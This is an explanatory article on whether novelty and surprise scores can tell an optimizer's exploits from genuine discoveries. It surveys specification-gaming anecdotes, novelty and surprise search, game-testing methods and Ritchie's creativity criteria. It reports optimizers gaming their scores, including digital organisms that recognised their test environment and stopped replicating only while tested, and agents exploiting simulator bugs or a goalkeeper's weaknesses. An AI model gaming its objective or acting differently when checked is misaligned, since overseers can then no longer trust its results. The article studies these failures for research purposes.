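# Can novelty and surprise measures tell an optimizer's exploit from a genuine discovery?

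## Exploits, discoveries and what a measure would have to do

Novelty and surprise measures quantify how unusual an observation is, compared with either stored observations or an observer's expectations. Psychologists and neuroscientists use them to model attention and learning, and engineers use them to find odd cases in medical diagnosis, text processing and security. Their use in automated search is less settled. Programs that search for good designs, strategies or proofs often return unplanned results that score very well. Some of these are real advances, but others score well only because the program has found a fault in the scoring. Both kinds can have the same score, and telling them apart takes experts time, so a formula that did even part of the sorting would be useful.

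### Optimizers and their objectives

An optimizer is any process that searches for outputs that score high on a given objective. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions with random changes and breeds from the ones with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. In a newer kind of search, a language model writes candidates, a test scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as material for the next round. In every case the score steers the search, and anything the designers wanted but left out of the score has no influence on the search.

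The score, or specified objective, is the formula, test, simulator or checker that the optimizer runs against. The intended objective is what the designers wanted that score to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are so obvious to people that they can easily forget to specify one.

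Designers can check a score against their intention only for solutions they can imagine, and there the two mostly agree, because otherwise somebody would have noticed. A search that goes beyond those solutions reaches ones nobody has checked. A high score there may belong to something good that nobody had thought of, or the score may no longer match the intention. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' anecdotes, which include plenty of both. Better optimizers go further beyond the solutions designers imagined. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can turn a slight misspecification into an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it.

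An exploit is a result that scores high on the specified objective but fails the intended one. A discovery is an unexpected result that succeeds on both. Suppose a parcel firm uses an optimizer to plan its delivery rounds and scores each plan by the driving time that the vans' satellite trackers report.

In the exploit, the best-scoring plan sends the vans through long tunnels, where the trackers lose their signal and stop counting driving time. Reported driving time falls by 30%, but the parcels arrive later than before.

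In the discovery, the best plan takes a longer route that avoids turns across oncoming traffic. Reported driving time falls by 30%, and the parcels arrive earlier.

A discovery has to be unexpected, but an exploit may be one that the designers partly expected, or one that looks like any other plan until somebody times the parcels. Both definitions also depend on whose intention counts. Krakovna and colleagues grant that finding a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know how strong an algorithm is. They place solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the specification was, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They wrote in 2020 that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the solutions on this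 spectrum.

### Novelty, surprise, interestingness and value

Novelty is the distance of a result from a reference set of earlier results, and it doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Computing it requires a store of those results and a way to measure the distance between any two. The simplest version looks for an exact match. A more useful one groups the stored results into clusters and counts a new result as novel when it is too far from the centre of every cluster. The parcel firm could describe each plan by the roads it uses and measure the distance to the nearest plan in its archive. Both of the plans above might well be far from anything in the archive.

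Surprise is the degree to which a result violates an observer's expectations or changes its beliefs, so it requires an observer with a predictor or a set of beliefs. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish it from novelty with the example of a driver who thinks he has pressed the unlock button but finds the car door locked. He is surprised because he expected the door to be unlocked, although a locked door is not new to him. They think that novelty without surprise may not exist, at least for an observer who is always expecting something. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making long sequences of choices, makes the same distinction. In its model, novelty depends on how rarely a person has been in a given state, and surprise on how unlikely the move to that state was, given the previous state and the action taken. The participants' behaviour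 was consistent with surprise changing how fast they learned and novelty leading them to explore.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) sorts ten published measures of surprise into two main kinds: "puzzlement", how puzzling an observation is, and "enlightenment", how much it has changed the observer's beliefs. The simplest measure of puzzlement is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the outcome. An outcome with probability 1/8, for example, has a surprisal of 3 bits. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, show the weakness of surprisal with a dartboard on which every landing point is equally likely. Every throw has high surprisal because each landing point is very improbable, yet nobody is astonished or learns anything. Subtracting the surprisal of the most likely outcome brings the dartboard's score down to zero,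 but this correction assumes that somebody knows the true probabilities.

Surprise also depends on how the observer describes what happened. Barto and colleagues retell Palm's example of a lottery that draws the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. This draw is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, but far more surprising. According to Palm, people respond to the probability of getting any draw with such a simple description, which is low because very few draws have one.

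Interestingness is the loosest of the four terms. An interestingness measure is any score meant to identify results that deserve further attention, and it may draw on a predictor, human ratings or both. Barto and colleagues describe an early example that uses a predictor, the "curiosity reward" of Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues, which an agent receives for learning progress. The reward disappears where the agent has learned all there is to learn, and also where there is no regularity to find, as on a television screen full of static.

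Value is how good a result is for somebody, as measured by a rating or by a formula that stands in for one. Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that write, paint or make conjectures, commonly require value as well as novelty. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) describes a study that supports requiring both, in which judges found random statements more surprising than anything that people or programs had composed but rated them poorly on every other criterion. An engineering scheme in the same survey puts effectiveness first because engineers have no interest in the novelty of a product that does not work.

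The two delivery plans differ in value, since customers would welcome one and complain about the other. But this is true only if the customers do the rating. If the firm computes value from the tracker reports, both plans get the same excellent score, and "value" just means the specified objective. It therefore matters what goes into a score, and its published name is an unreliable guide to that. Lamb and colleagues cite a system whose "novelty" measures belief change. Many statistical methods classify an input as novel when its estimated probability is low. Barto and colleagues reject this as a misuse of the term, because an event that happened once, years ago, may be very unlikely to recur and still be familiar when it does.

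### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Measures of belief change need a way to say how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)],

that is, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, averaged with p as the weights. Osborne and Keller work it out for two coins. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads one time in four. Heads contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is 0.5, and tails contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾), which is about −0.29, so the divergence is 0.2075 bits. With the coins the other way round it is 0.1887 bits. The order matters, then, and the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, but it is never negative and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

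Bayesian surprise applies this formula to an observer's beliefs, with p as the beliefs after an observation and q as the beliefs before it. Suppose an observer has one of these two coins and thinks it equally likely to be either. One head raises the probability of the fair coin from 1/2 to 2/3, a Bayesian surprise of 0.08 bits. Ten heads in a row raise it from 1/2 to above 0.999, a Bayesian surprise of nearly one bit, which is the maximum for two equally likely hypotheses. An eleventh head has a surprisal of about one bit, because a fair coin was just as likely to come up tails, but its Bayesian surprise is almost zero.

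Wang and colleagues worry that observers with long experience become too stubborn to register a real discovery. Their example is the J particle, found by Samuel Ting, which lived unusually long for its class. They argue that a single such observation would hardly shift well-established beliefs about particle lifetimes. That seems right if the observer's hypotheses are all about the typical lifetime, but a physicist who had also reserved some probability for a new kind of particle could have changed their beliefs a lot. Under Bayes' theorem, however, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, so a firm that has never considered a tracker fault cannot come to believe in one by updating on tracker reports.

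### Flagging and classifying

A measure could help the people who check an optimizer's results in either of two ways. It could flag a result for human review without identifying what kind of result it is, or it could classify the result as an exploit or a discovery. Showing that a measure flags well requires different evidence from showing that it classifies well.

A measure used for flagging should give reviewers a shorter queue with a higher share of exploits and discoveries. Imagine that the parcel firm's optimizer returns 1,000 plans, of which 980 are ordinary, 10 are exploits and 10 are discoveries, and that the staff have time to examine 50. Fifty plans picked at random would contain one of the 20 on average. A measure that put 15 of them in the queue would help a great deal, even if the staff still had to work out which were exploits and which were discoveries. Random picking is too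 weak a baseline, though, because exploits and discoveries both score high on the specified objective. The measure ought to beat simply examining the 50 plans with the best scores. A fair trial also has to count the exploits and discoveries left out of the queue, and exploits that look ordinary are the most likely to be missed.

Classifying requires labelled cases of both exploits and discoveries. The labels must come from a check against the intended objective, such as timing the parcels, and not from the measure under test. Results are usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 50%. With ten exploits and ten discoveries there are a hundred pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the exploit gets the higher score. An AUROC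 of 20% would be as useful as 80%, because the firm could reverse the scale. With samples this small, a measure no better than chance will reach 63% or more about one time in six.

An AUROC measures how well exploits are separated from the cases chosen as negatives, so only an AUROC computed against discoveries is evidence that a measure can tell exploits from discoveries. A measure that ranks all twenty unusual plans above the 980 ordinary ones has an AUROC of 100% for exploits against ordinary plans. Its AUROC for exploits against discoveries may still be 50%, because if both kinds surprise an observer equally, the surprise doesn't change the odds between them.

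For evolved robots, game moves, GPU programs and machine-made proofs, the question is whether a high novelty, surprise or interestingness score helps tell an exploit from a genuine discovery, or is only a reason for someone to examine the result.

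## Evolved behaviour that surprised its researchers

The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues is the closest thing evolutionary search has to a set of labelled cases. The organizers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a selection of 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. Most contributors had worked out what caused the odd result, so most anecdotes explain the mechanism, and an outsider can use them as an informal set of exploits and discoveries.

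### The four categories

Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four categories but don't say how many are in each. Several headings cover the work of two or three teams. Counting each team's story separately gives eight per category, excluding Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which the paper describes as a comparison.

| Category | What happened | Headings | Stories by team | Nearest label |
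|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score did not measure what the experimenter had in mind | 5 | 8 | Exploit |
| Unintended debugging | The search made use of a bug in the simulator or hardware | 6 | 8 | Mostly exploit |
| Exceeded expectations | The search found a legitimate solution that nobody had considered or thought possible | 8 | 8 | Discovery |
| Convergence with biology | The search produced something that also occurs in nature, such as parasites | 8 | 8 | Mixed, often neither |

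The labels are only a rough guide to which entries are exploits and which are discoveries. One entry under "unintended debugging" is a simulated robot arm whose main motor had stopped working after a change to the simulator. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow away slowly and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The movement is a discovery because, despite the bug, the arm did what its designers had asked for. The entries under "convergence with biology" include evolved programs that filled up with junk code, because a random change is less likely to harm a program with more junk. This is neither an exploit nor a discovery, since nobody wanted the junk and it didn't raise the score.

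The equal counts also don't measure how often each kind of surprise occurs. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises people most often when a score selects for the wrong thing.

### Two exploits and two discoveries

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. In the simulator, a number too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero. Some of the evolved controllers braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and they received a perfect score because zero force implied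 no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and the time steps became so large that the robots' lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team prevented this by raising the minimum body size, increasing the damping at ground contact and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

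Babak Hodjat's case began much like Feldt's. He was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to learn which of several input signals to pass on. The system returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do this. Hodjat's team assumed that evolution had found an exploit, and ran the solution on every possible input to expose the bug in the scoring. It got every case right. The logic engine evaluated rules in a fixed order, and the evolved program used that order as part of its logic. The rules were correct on that engine, though they might fail on one that used a different order.

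Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They first built a library of gaits in simulation with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell, in this case the fastest gait. Each cell represented a different combination of the percentages of time that the six feet touched the ground. The team thought no gait could fill the cell with 0% for all six feet, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

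Feldt and Hodjat each had a result that seemed too good to be true, and both suspected a bug. Their surprise did not help distinguish an exploit from a genuine discovery. To do that, Feldt had to trace the force calculation, and Hodjat had to run all the inputs.

### What the collection leaves out

The collection cannot test whether surprise separates exploits from discoveries, because its organizers collected only surprises. If surprise is scored yes or no, every anecdote scores yes, so every exploit ties with every discovery and the AUROC for telling them apart is 50%. A graded score might do better, but the contributors did not record how surprised they were at the time, and they wrote their accounts after they knew the outcome. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, which makes other people's surprises look predictable. They suggest that future studies take physiological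 measurements while experimenters work, though they expect this to be expensive.

The collection also has no ordinary runs, so there are no false alarms to count and it cannot test flagging either.

The anecdotes also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, which may matter most. Charles Ofria almost missed one when he tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the inputs of the test environment and stop replicating there, so they passed the test. Ofria found out only because replication rates in the main population started to rise again. If he hadn't been tracking those rates, the run would have looked normal and he would not have reported the exploit.

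A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same gaps. It presents 26 anecdotes from several fields of machine learning, including reinforcement learning and language models. Dharna and colleagues were also looking for unexpected behaviour, so their set is no better for measuring how often surprise leads to an exploit.

### How novelty search and surprise search score a result

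One of the surprises in the Lehman collection led to a numerical measure. Kenneth Stanley was using Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing the parents of the next generation. As he bred new versions of an alien face, the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car he had never set out to make. This gave him the idea for novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the objective and breeds from the candidates that differ most from the others.

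The experimenter first has to choose a behaviour description, which is a short list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze it could be the place where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is then its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours y₁, …, yₖ in this space of descriptions:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, yᵢ).

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that scored high on novelty. Because of the archive, a candidate scores low on novelty if it falls in an area the search has already explored.

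Surprise search replaces the stored behaviours with predicted ones. In the version that Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Surprise Search*, tested in 2016, the algorithm groups each generation's behaviours into clusters and pairs every cluster with its counterpart in the generation before. It then assumes that each cluster's centre will move again as it moved last time. If c₁ and c₂ are the centres in the last two generations, with c₂ the more recent, the predicted centre is p = c₂ + (c₂ − c₁). The surprise of a candidate is its mean distance to the n nearest predictions:

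surprise(x) = (1/n) Σ d(x, pⱼ).

Novelty and surprise scores can disagree. The driver's locked car door was surprising without being novel. *Searching for Surprise*, by Yannakakis and Liapis, gives an example of the opposite case, a game in which players predict the next card. If every card so far has been different, another new card is as novel as a card can be but hardly surprising, because the players have come to expect new cards.

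Neither formula includes the objective or a term for whether the behaviour is valid. Suppose, for example, a designer wants a two-legged robot that runs as far as possible along a straight track in ten seconds. The archive holds three ordinary gaits, and the search returns two robots that go about twice as far. One vibrates along the track by exploiting a collision bug like the one in Cheney's simulator, and the other has a bounding gait that would work on a real floor. With k = 3, each robot's novelty is its mean distance to the three archived gaits, which depends heavily on the behaviour description.

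| | Finishing point | Time a foot is on the ground | Footfalls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three archived gaits | 3, 4 and 5 m | 60, 65 and 70% | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Vibrating robot (exploit) | 10 m | 65% | 60 |
| Bounding robot (discovery) | 9.7 m | 30% | 3 |
| **Novelty of the exploit** | 6.0 | 3.3 | 57 |
| **Novelty of the discovery** | 5.7 | 35 | 0.7 |

The two are almost equally novel when measured by finishing point, with the exploit scoring slightly higher. The discovery is about ten times as novel as the exploit when measured by foot contact, because the exploit touches the ground about as much as an ordinary gait does. The exploit is far more novel when measured by footfalls. A designer could use footfalls to catch this exploit, but would have to know beforehand that the simulator had a fault that rewarded very fast contacts. Footfalls might be useless for catching exploits of a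 different fault.

The surprise score has the same weakness, and it also changes as the population changes. Take finishing points again, with a single cluster. If the average robot finished at 3 m two generations ago and at 4 m in the last one, the prediction is 5 m. The exploit's surprise is then 5.0 and the discovery's is 4.7. If the exploit then spreads to half the population while the other half still finishes at 4 m, the average rises from 4 m to 7 m, and the next prediction is 10 m. The exploit now has a surprise of zero, and the discovery has 0.3. The exploit's novelty also falls, because its nearest neighbours are now copies of it. A reviewer who looked only at the latest generation could miss an exploit because it had already spread.

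Yannakakis and Liapis suggest combining surprise search with a minimum value that every candidate must reach. The minimum would exclude useless oddities, but if value were measured by distance covered, the vibrating robot would pass easily, just as the tunnel plan passed on reported driving time.

### The maze experiments

Gravina and colleagues tested whether surprise search solves problems in which the obvious score misleads the search. They did not design it to detect exploits. They used two simulated mazes, "medium" and "hard", from earlier work on novelty search. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four that responded when the goal was in range. A run succeeded if a robot was within five units of the goal after 400 simulation steps. Each algorithm had 50 runs per maze, with 250 robots per generation and at most 300 generations.

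Objective search rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal. The hard maze has a dead end near the goal, and objective search tended to get stuck there with a fitness of about 260 out of 300. A robot has to pass through areas of much lower fitness to solve the maze. Novelty search scored a robot by the mean distance to the 15 nearest finishing points, and surprise search scored it by the distance to the nearest prediction.

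| | Objective search | Novelty search | Surprise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 35 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Medium maze, mean evaluations needed | 48,266 | 18,993 | 14,897 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | Few | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard maze, mean evaluations needed | 72,427 | 27,167 | 21,390 |

Both methods clearly beat objective search. The evidence that surprise search beats novelty search is weaker. Based on the published spreads, the gap in evaluations between the two is about 1.6 standard errors in the medium maze and 1.7 in the hard one, so chance could account for it. Gravina and colleagues also tried many cluster counts for surprise search and kept the one that solved each maze most often, while novelty search ran with settings from the earlier work. A version of surprise search with random prediction points did badly, which is good evidence that the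 predictions were useful. A longer study, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017), added two more complex mazes and 60 generated ones. Surprise search was the fastest and most successful method on the generated mazes.

These results support using novelty and surprise to guide a search. They provide little evidence about whether the same measures can be used to judge what the search finds, because the experimenters measured success separately, by the robot's final distance from the goal.

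### Novelty-driven search and faults

A search that rewards unusual behaviour should also find unusual faults, which can include faults in the novelty measure itself. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red. He first rewarded the agent for novelty. The program kept an index of shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match in the index. The agent left the first room quickly, as Whidden had hoped, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations of pixels. Noise is known to attract curious agents in this way. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen. Because novelty was the specified objective in his set-up, the most novel screens were evidence of an exploit and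 not of progress in the game.

Another case in the same paper shows that similar gaits can be labelled differently. Sumeet Batra and colleagues used a method based on novelty search to collect as many gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Such simulations usually end a trial when the torso drops below a certain height, but the team removed that rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and compare it to the six-legged robot's elbow walk, which Lehman and colleagues had classed as a legitimate solution. Foot contact can't distinguish the two gaits, because it is near 0% for every foot in both. Both labels are defensible because the designers wanted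 different things. A robot with damaged legs can use any gait that moves it, whereas the humanoid's task was to walk.

Some researchers look for faults on purpose. Feldt's aircraft controllers led to early proposals for using evolution to find software bugs, and game studios now use related methods because their worlds are too large to test by hand. These methods generally separate the exploration policy, which determines where to go, from the test oracle, which determines whether something is a bug. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. Its evaluation, which included two commercial combat games, found three new bugs that the developers confirmed. Wuji detected bugs with four oracles that its makers had derived from 1,349 real bugs. The survey also covers work at the games company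 Electronic Arts, where agents rewarded for novel actions reached more of a complex 3D scenario than earlier methods had, and cMarlTest, in which two curious agents covered more of a game than one. Greater coverage gives an oracle more to check, but the oracle is still needed to identify the bugs.

Work outside games also uses novelty to guide the search and a separate signal to identify failures. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, which measures the novelty of test scenarios to find varied ones that end in a crash. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why novelty is useful here. A test of a trained agent often returns only pass or fail, with no indication of how close a pass came to failing. The search then has no gradient to follow, so it is reasonable to try a wide variety of tests instead. However,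 *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that a buggy environment can break the learning process of curiosity-driven agents, which is a problem when they are used to find bugs.

The most detailed recent case is from the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to score by exploiting weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper. They first trained 20 agents independently with ordinary reinforcement learning. All 20 learned one of two shots, a snapshot from the left (nine) or a backhand from the right (eleven).

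Their own method trains agents one after another and uses a simple novelty rule. After an agent finishes training, it scores 100 goals, and the program records its average shooting position and most common type of shot. Later agents get no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. The program doesn't record strategies that score less than 10% of the time. A run of 30 agents took 48 hours on one computer. The team showed its first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

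Six matches are good evidence that a distance rule can flag exploits for a reviewer. Fuchs and colleagues do not report how the developers judged the other strategies, so the share of false alarms is unknown. They also say that their method does not distinguish exploits from intended ways of scoring, so a human expert has to do that after the search.

Even with a description as concrete as shot type and position, the rule missed some behaviour. Some agents scored without shooting, and the program at first did not record these strategies because it recorded only shots. Another agent shot from two different places depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying them. Two runs with different random starting points also found partly different strategies. If an exploit does not appear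 in a new run after a repair, the repair may have worked or the search may have found other strategies instead, so playtesters still have to try the old exploit by hand.

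## Ritchie's criteria for judging a program's output

The distance rules in novelty search and in the ice hockey experiment don't measure how good a result is. Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist who worked on joke-writing programs, proposed a framework that does. *Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001) lists 14 criteria for judging how creatively a program has behaved. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) revises two of them and adds four more. Several of the criteria look for output that is unusual but good. A discovery fits that description, but so does an exploit if its score is the only evidence of quality.

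### Items, ratings and thresholds

The framework starts from the basic items, which are all possible outputs of the type a program produces. For a program that writes riddles, these are all finite sequences of words and punctuation marks, most of which are gibberish. Judges rate items on two scales from 0 to 1. Typicality (typ) is the extent to which an item is an example of the intended kind of thing, and value (val) is how good an example it is.

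Ritchie illustrates the two ratings with a test of JAPE, a program that made punning riddles. *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (Colton, Pease and Ritchie, 2001) quotes a riddle in which a cross between a monkey and a peach is an "ape-ricot". JAPE's makers showed its output to schoolchildren and asked whether each item was a joke, which corresponds to typ, and how funny it was, which corresponds to val. On average, the children thought the items were jokes and fairly funny, though not as funny as jokes from joke books.

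The framework also needs two sets of items. The result set R contains what the program produced in one or more runs. The inspiring set I contains the known examples that guided the program's construction, such as poems the programmer had in mind or a database the program draws on. For a program built by machine learning, the training data could serve as I.

Ritchie splits novelty into two properties instead of having judges rate it directly. The first is low typicality, which means that an item departs from the norms of its genre. The second is absence from I, which means that the program did not simply reproduce one of the examples it was built from.

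Four thresholds turn the ratings into criteria. An item is typical if its typ rating is at least α, untypical if its typ rating is at most β, and valued if its val rating is at least γ. A program meets a criterion if its score is above θ. Most people who used the criteria left out θ and reported the scores directly, and Ritchie later thought this might be better. The 18 criteria fall into nine groups.

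| Group | Criteria | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Basic success | 1, 2, 9 | Are the results examples of the intended kind, and do they include the known examples? |
| Quality | 3, 4 | Are the results good, whether typical or not? |
| Conventional skill | 5 | Are the typical results good? |
| Unconventional skill | 6, 7, 8a | Are there results that are untypical but good? |
| Not copying | 10a | Are the results absent from I? |
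| Basic success without copying | 11, 13, 15 | Are the results outside I examples of the intended kind? |
| Quality without copying | 12, 14, 16 | Are the results outside I good? |
| Conventional skill without copying | 17 | Are many of the results outside I both typical and good? |
| Unconventional skill without copying | 18 | Are many of the results outside I untypical but good? |

The criteria for untypical but valued output are the closest to a test for discoveries. Let V be the valued results, U the untypical results, and n(X) the number of items in a set X. The formulas for these criteria and for not copying are then:

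| Criterion | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Share of all results that are untypical and valued | n(V ∩ U) / n(R) |
| 7 | Share of untypical results that are valued | n(V ∩ U) / n(U) |
| 8a | Share of valued results that are untypical | n(V ∩ U) / n(V) |
| 18 | Share of results outside I that are untypical and valued | n((V ∩ U) − I) / n(R − I) |
| 10a | Share of results that are outside I | 1 − n(I ∩ R) / n(R) |

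The letter "a" marks the two criteria that Ritchie revised in 2007. The original versions could exceed 1, and they required dividing by zero in some ordinary cases, such as when a program copied nothing.

Criterion 10a detects only exact copies, so a famous poem with one word changed counts as new. Ritchie calls the lack of a similarity measure an important weakness. He suggests choosing a distance d and treating anything within d of the inspiring set as a copy, which would make this part of the framework much like the distance rule in novelty search.

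### The limits Ritchie set

Ritchie expects typ and val to come from human judges. In the 2001 paper, he treats the two ratings as a particular judge's viewpoint, so any verdict on a program depends on who rated its output.

Ritchie also excludes the program's inner workings. People usually judge a painting without knowing what went on in the painter's mind, and he wants to judge programs the same way. He also wants to avoid circularity, because if the definition of creativity includes a particular mechanism, no one can test whether that mechanism leads to creative results. Ritchie concedes that this may be his most contentious assumption, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose work he draws on, thinks that the process does matter. The exclusion makes it harder to tell exploits from discoveries. Feldt had to trace the simulator's force calculation to find out why his aircraft controllers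 scored so well, and typ, val, I and R include no information about such a calculation.

Ritchie also does not claim that the criteria are necessary for creativity or that the list is complete. He offers them as a set for assessors to choose from, and some of them conflict, since criterion 2 rewards typical results and criterion 6 rewards untypical ones. He objected when early users treated all 14 as a checklist with equal weights.

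The framework is for poems, stories, jokes and other works whose quality is a matter of judgement. Ritchie doubts whether such elaborate criteria suit a generator of timetables or chip designs, for which an algorithm can define success completely. Most optimizers are nominally closer to the timetable program, but someone still has to judge their results when the specified objective differs from the intended one.

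### Ten delivery plans

Suppose the parcel firm's optimizer returns ten delivery plans, none of which is in I. Five are typical and valued, three are typical and poor, and two are untypical and valued. The two untypical plans are the tunnel exploit and the genuine discovery, a plan that avoids turns across oncoming traffic.

The firm could take val from the specified objective, the driving time that the trackers report, or from judges who know that the parcels are supposed to arrive sooner and have timed the deliveries. If it uses the judges, the exploit loses its value and the other nine plans keep their ratings.

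| Criterion | val from the trackers | val from the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 7 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 8a | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 18 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 10a | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only val separated the exploit from the discovery, because typ, I and R are the same in both columns. The judges made that distinction when they timed the parcels, and the criteria only counted their findings. If val came from the trackers, a run would get the scores in the middle column whether it returned two exploits or two discoveries.

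The criteria also score sets rather than single items. If criterion 7 is 0.50, the firm knows that half of its untypical plans are poor but not which ones to inspect. It could go back to the ratings and list the plans in V ∩ U. With val from the trackers, this would be a sensible way to flag plans, since the staff would examine two plans instead of ten, and both deserve a look. But if one of the five typical and valued plans owed its short driving time to a tunnel on an ordinary route, the list would miss it, and it would count towards criterion 5 as conventional skill.

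### How much the ratings matter in practice

Ritchie reviews several early applications of the criteria, and they show the same dependence on val. One program, Dupond, paraphrased sentences by replacing some of their words. People compared its output with the original sentences, and the researchers tried defining value by whether a paraphrase kept the meaning and by whether it was easier to understand. For the version of Dupond that chose synonyms with few senses, criterion 7 was 0.545 under the first definition and 0.045 under the second, even though the sentences and their typicality ratings were the same.

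Divago, which invented concepts by blending existing ones, is a real example of taking val from the specified objective. It used a genetic algorithm to search for blends that met a stated goal, such as something that flies and can be used for transport. Its assessors computed val as how well each concept met the goal already guiding the search, rather than asking human judges for ratings. When Divago invented creatures, the average value was a perfect 1.0 and every untypical result counted as good. These scores are evidence that the search worked, but they would have been just as high if the goal had been badly specified. The assessors also defined typicality as closeness to I, merging two things that Ritchie had kept separate. He complained that such changes alter what the formulas mean while keeping the same notation.

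The results also depend on the thresholds. Gervás, who wrote the poetry program WASP, had volunteers rate 168 of its outputs and tried five combinations of thresholds, which gave values from 0 to 0.45 for criterion 7. In a study of 21 computer-generated melodies, 16 passed when the quality threshold was the middle of the rating scale, but only 8 passed when it was the average rating that judges gave to melodies by human composers. Ritchie suggests using ratings of human work to set thresholds, which at least gives them a meaning outside the program.

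### RASTER and iRASTER

A program can score well on the criteria without doing anything most people would call creative. Dan Ventura showed this in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* (2008), a thought experiment about a program that makes black-and-white pictures of recognizable scenes. He wanted to strengthen the framework by looking for ways it could fail. Ritchie had never claimed that meeting the criteria was sufficient for creativity.

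Ventura's imaginary program, RASTER, sets every pixel of an image at random. It then picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and measures the difference between the two. If the difference is below a threshold, RASTER returns the random image. Otherwise it starts again with a new random image and a new web picture.

The task rates images only on how recognizable they are, so typ and val are the same. Ventura considers what happens as the permitted difference shrinks towards zero. Every image RASTER returns is then almost identical to some web picture, and therefore recognizable. The average value of its results approaches 1, which meets criterion 3. The share of valued results also approaches 1, which meets criterion 4. RASTER has no inspiring set, so I is empty and no result can be in it, which meets criterion 10a.

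Ventura sets the other 15 aside. Criterion 9 requires dividing by the size of I, which is zero. The criteria for untypical but valued results cannot apply when typ and val are the same rating. The rest repeat criteria 3 and 4 or hold automatically. RASTER therefore meets all three criteria that apply to it.

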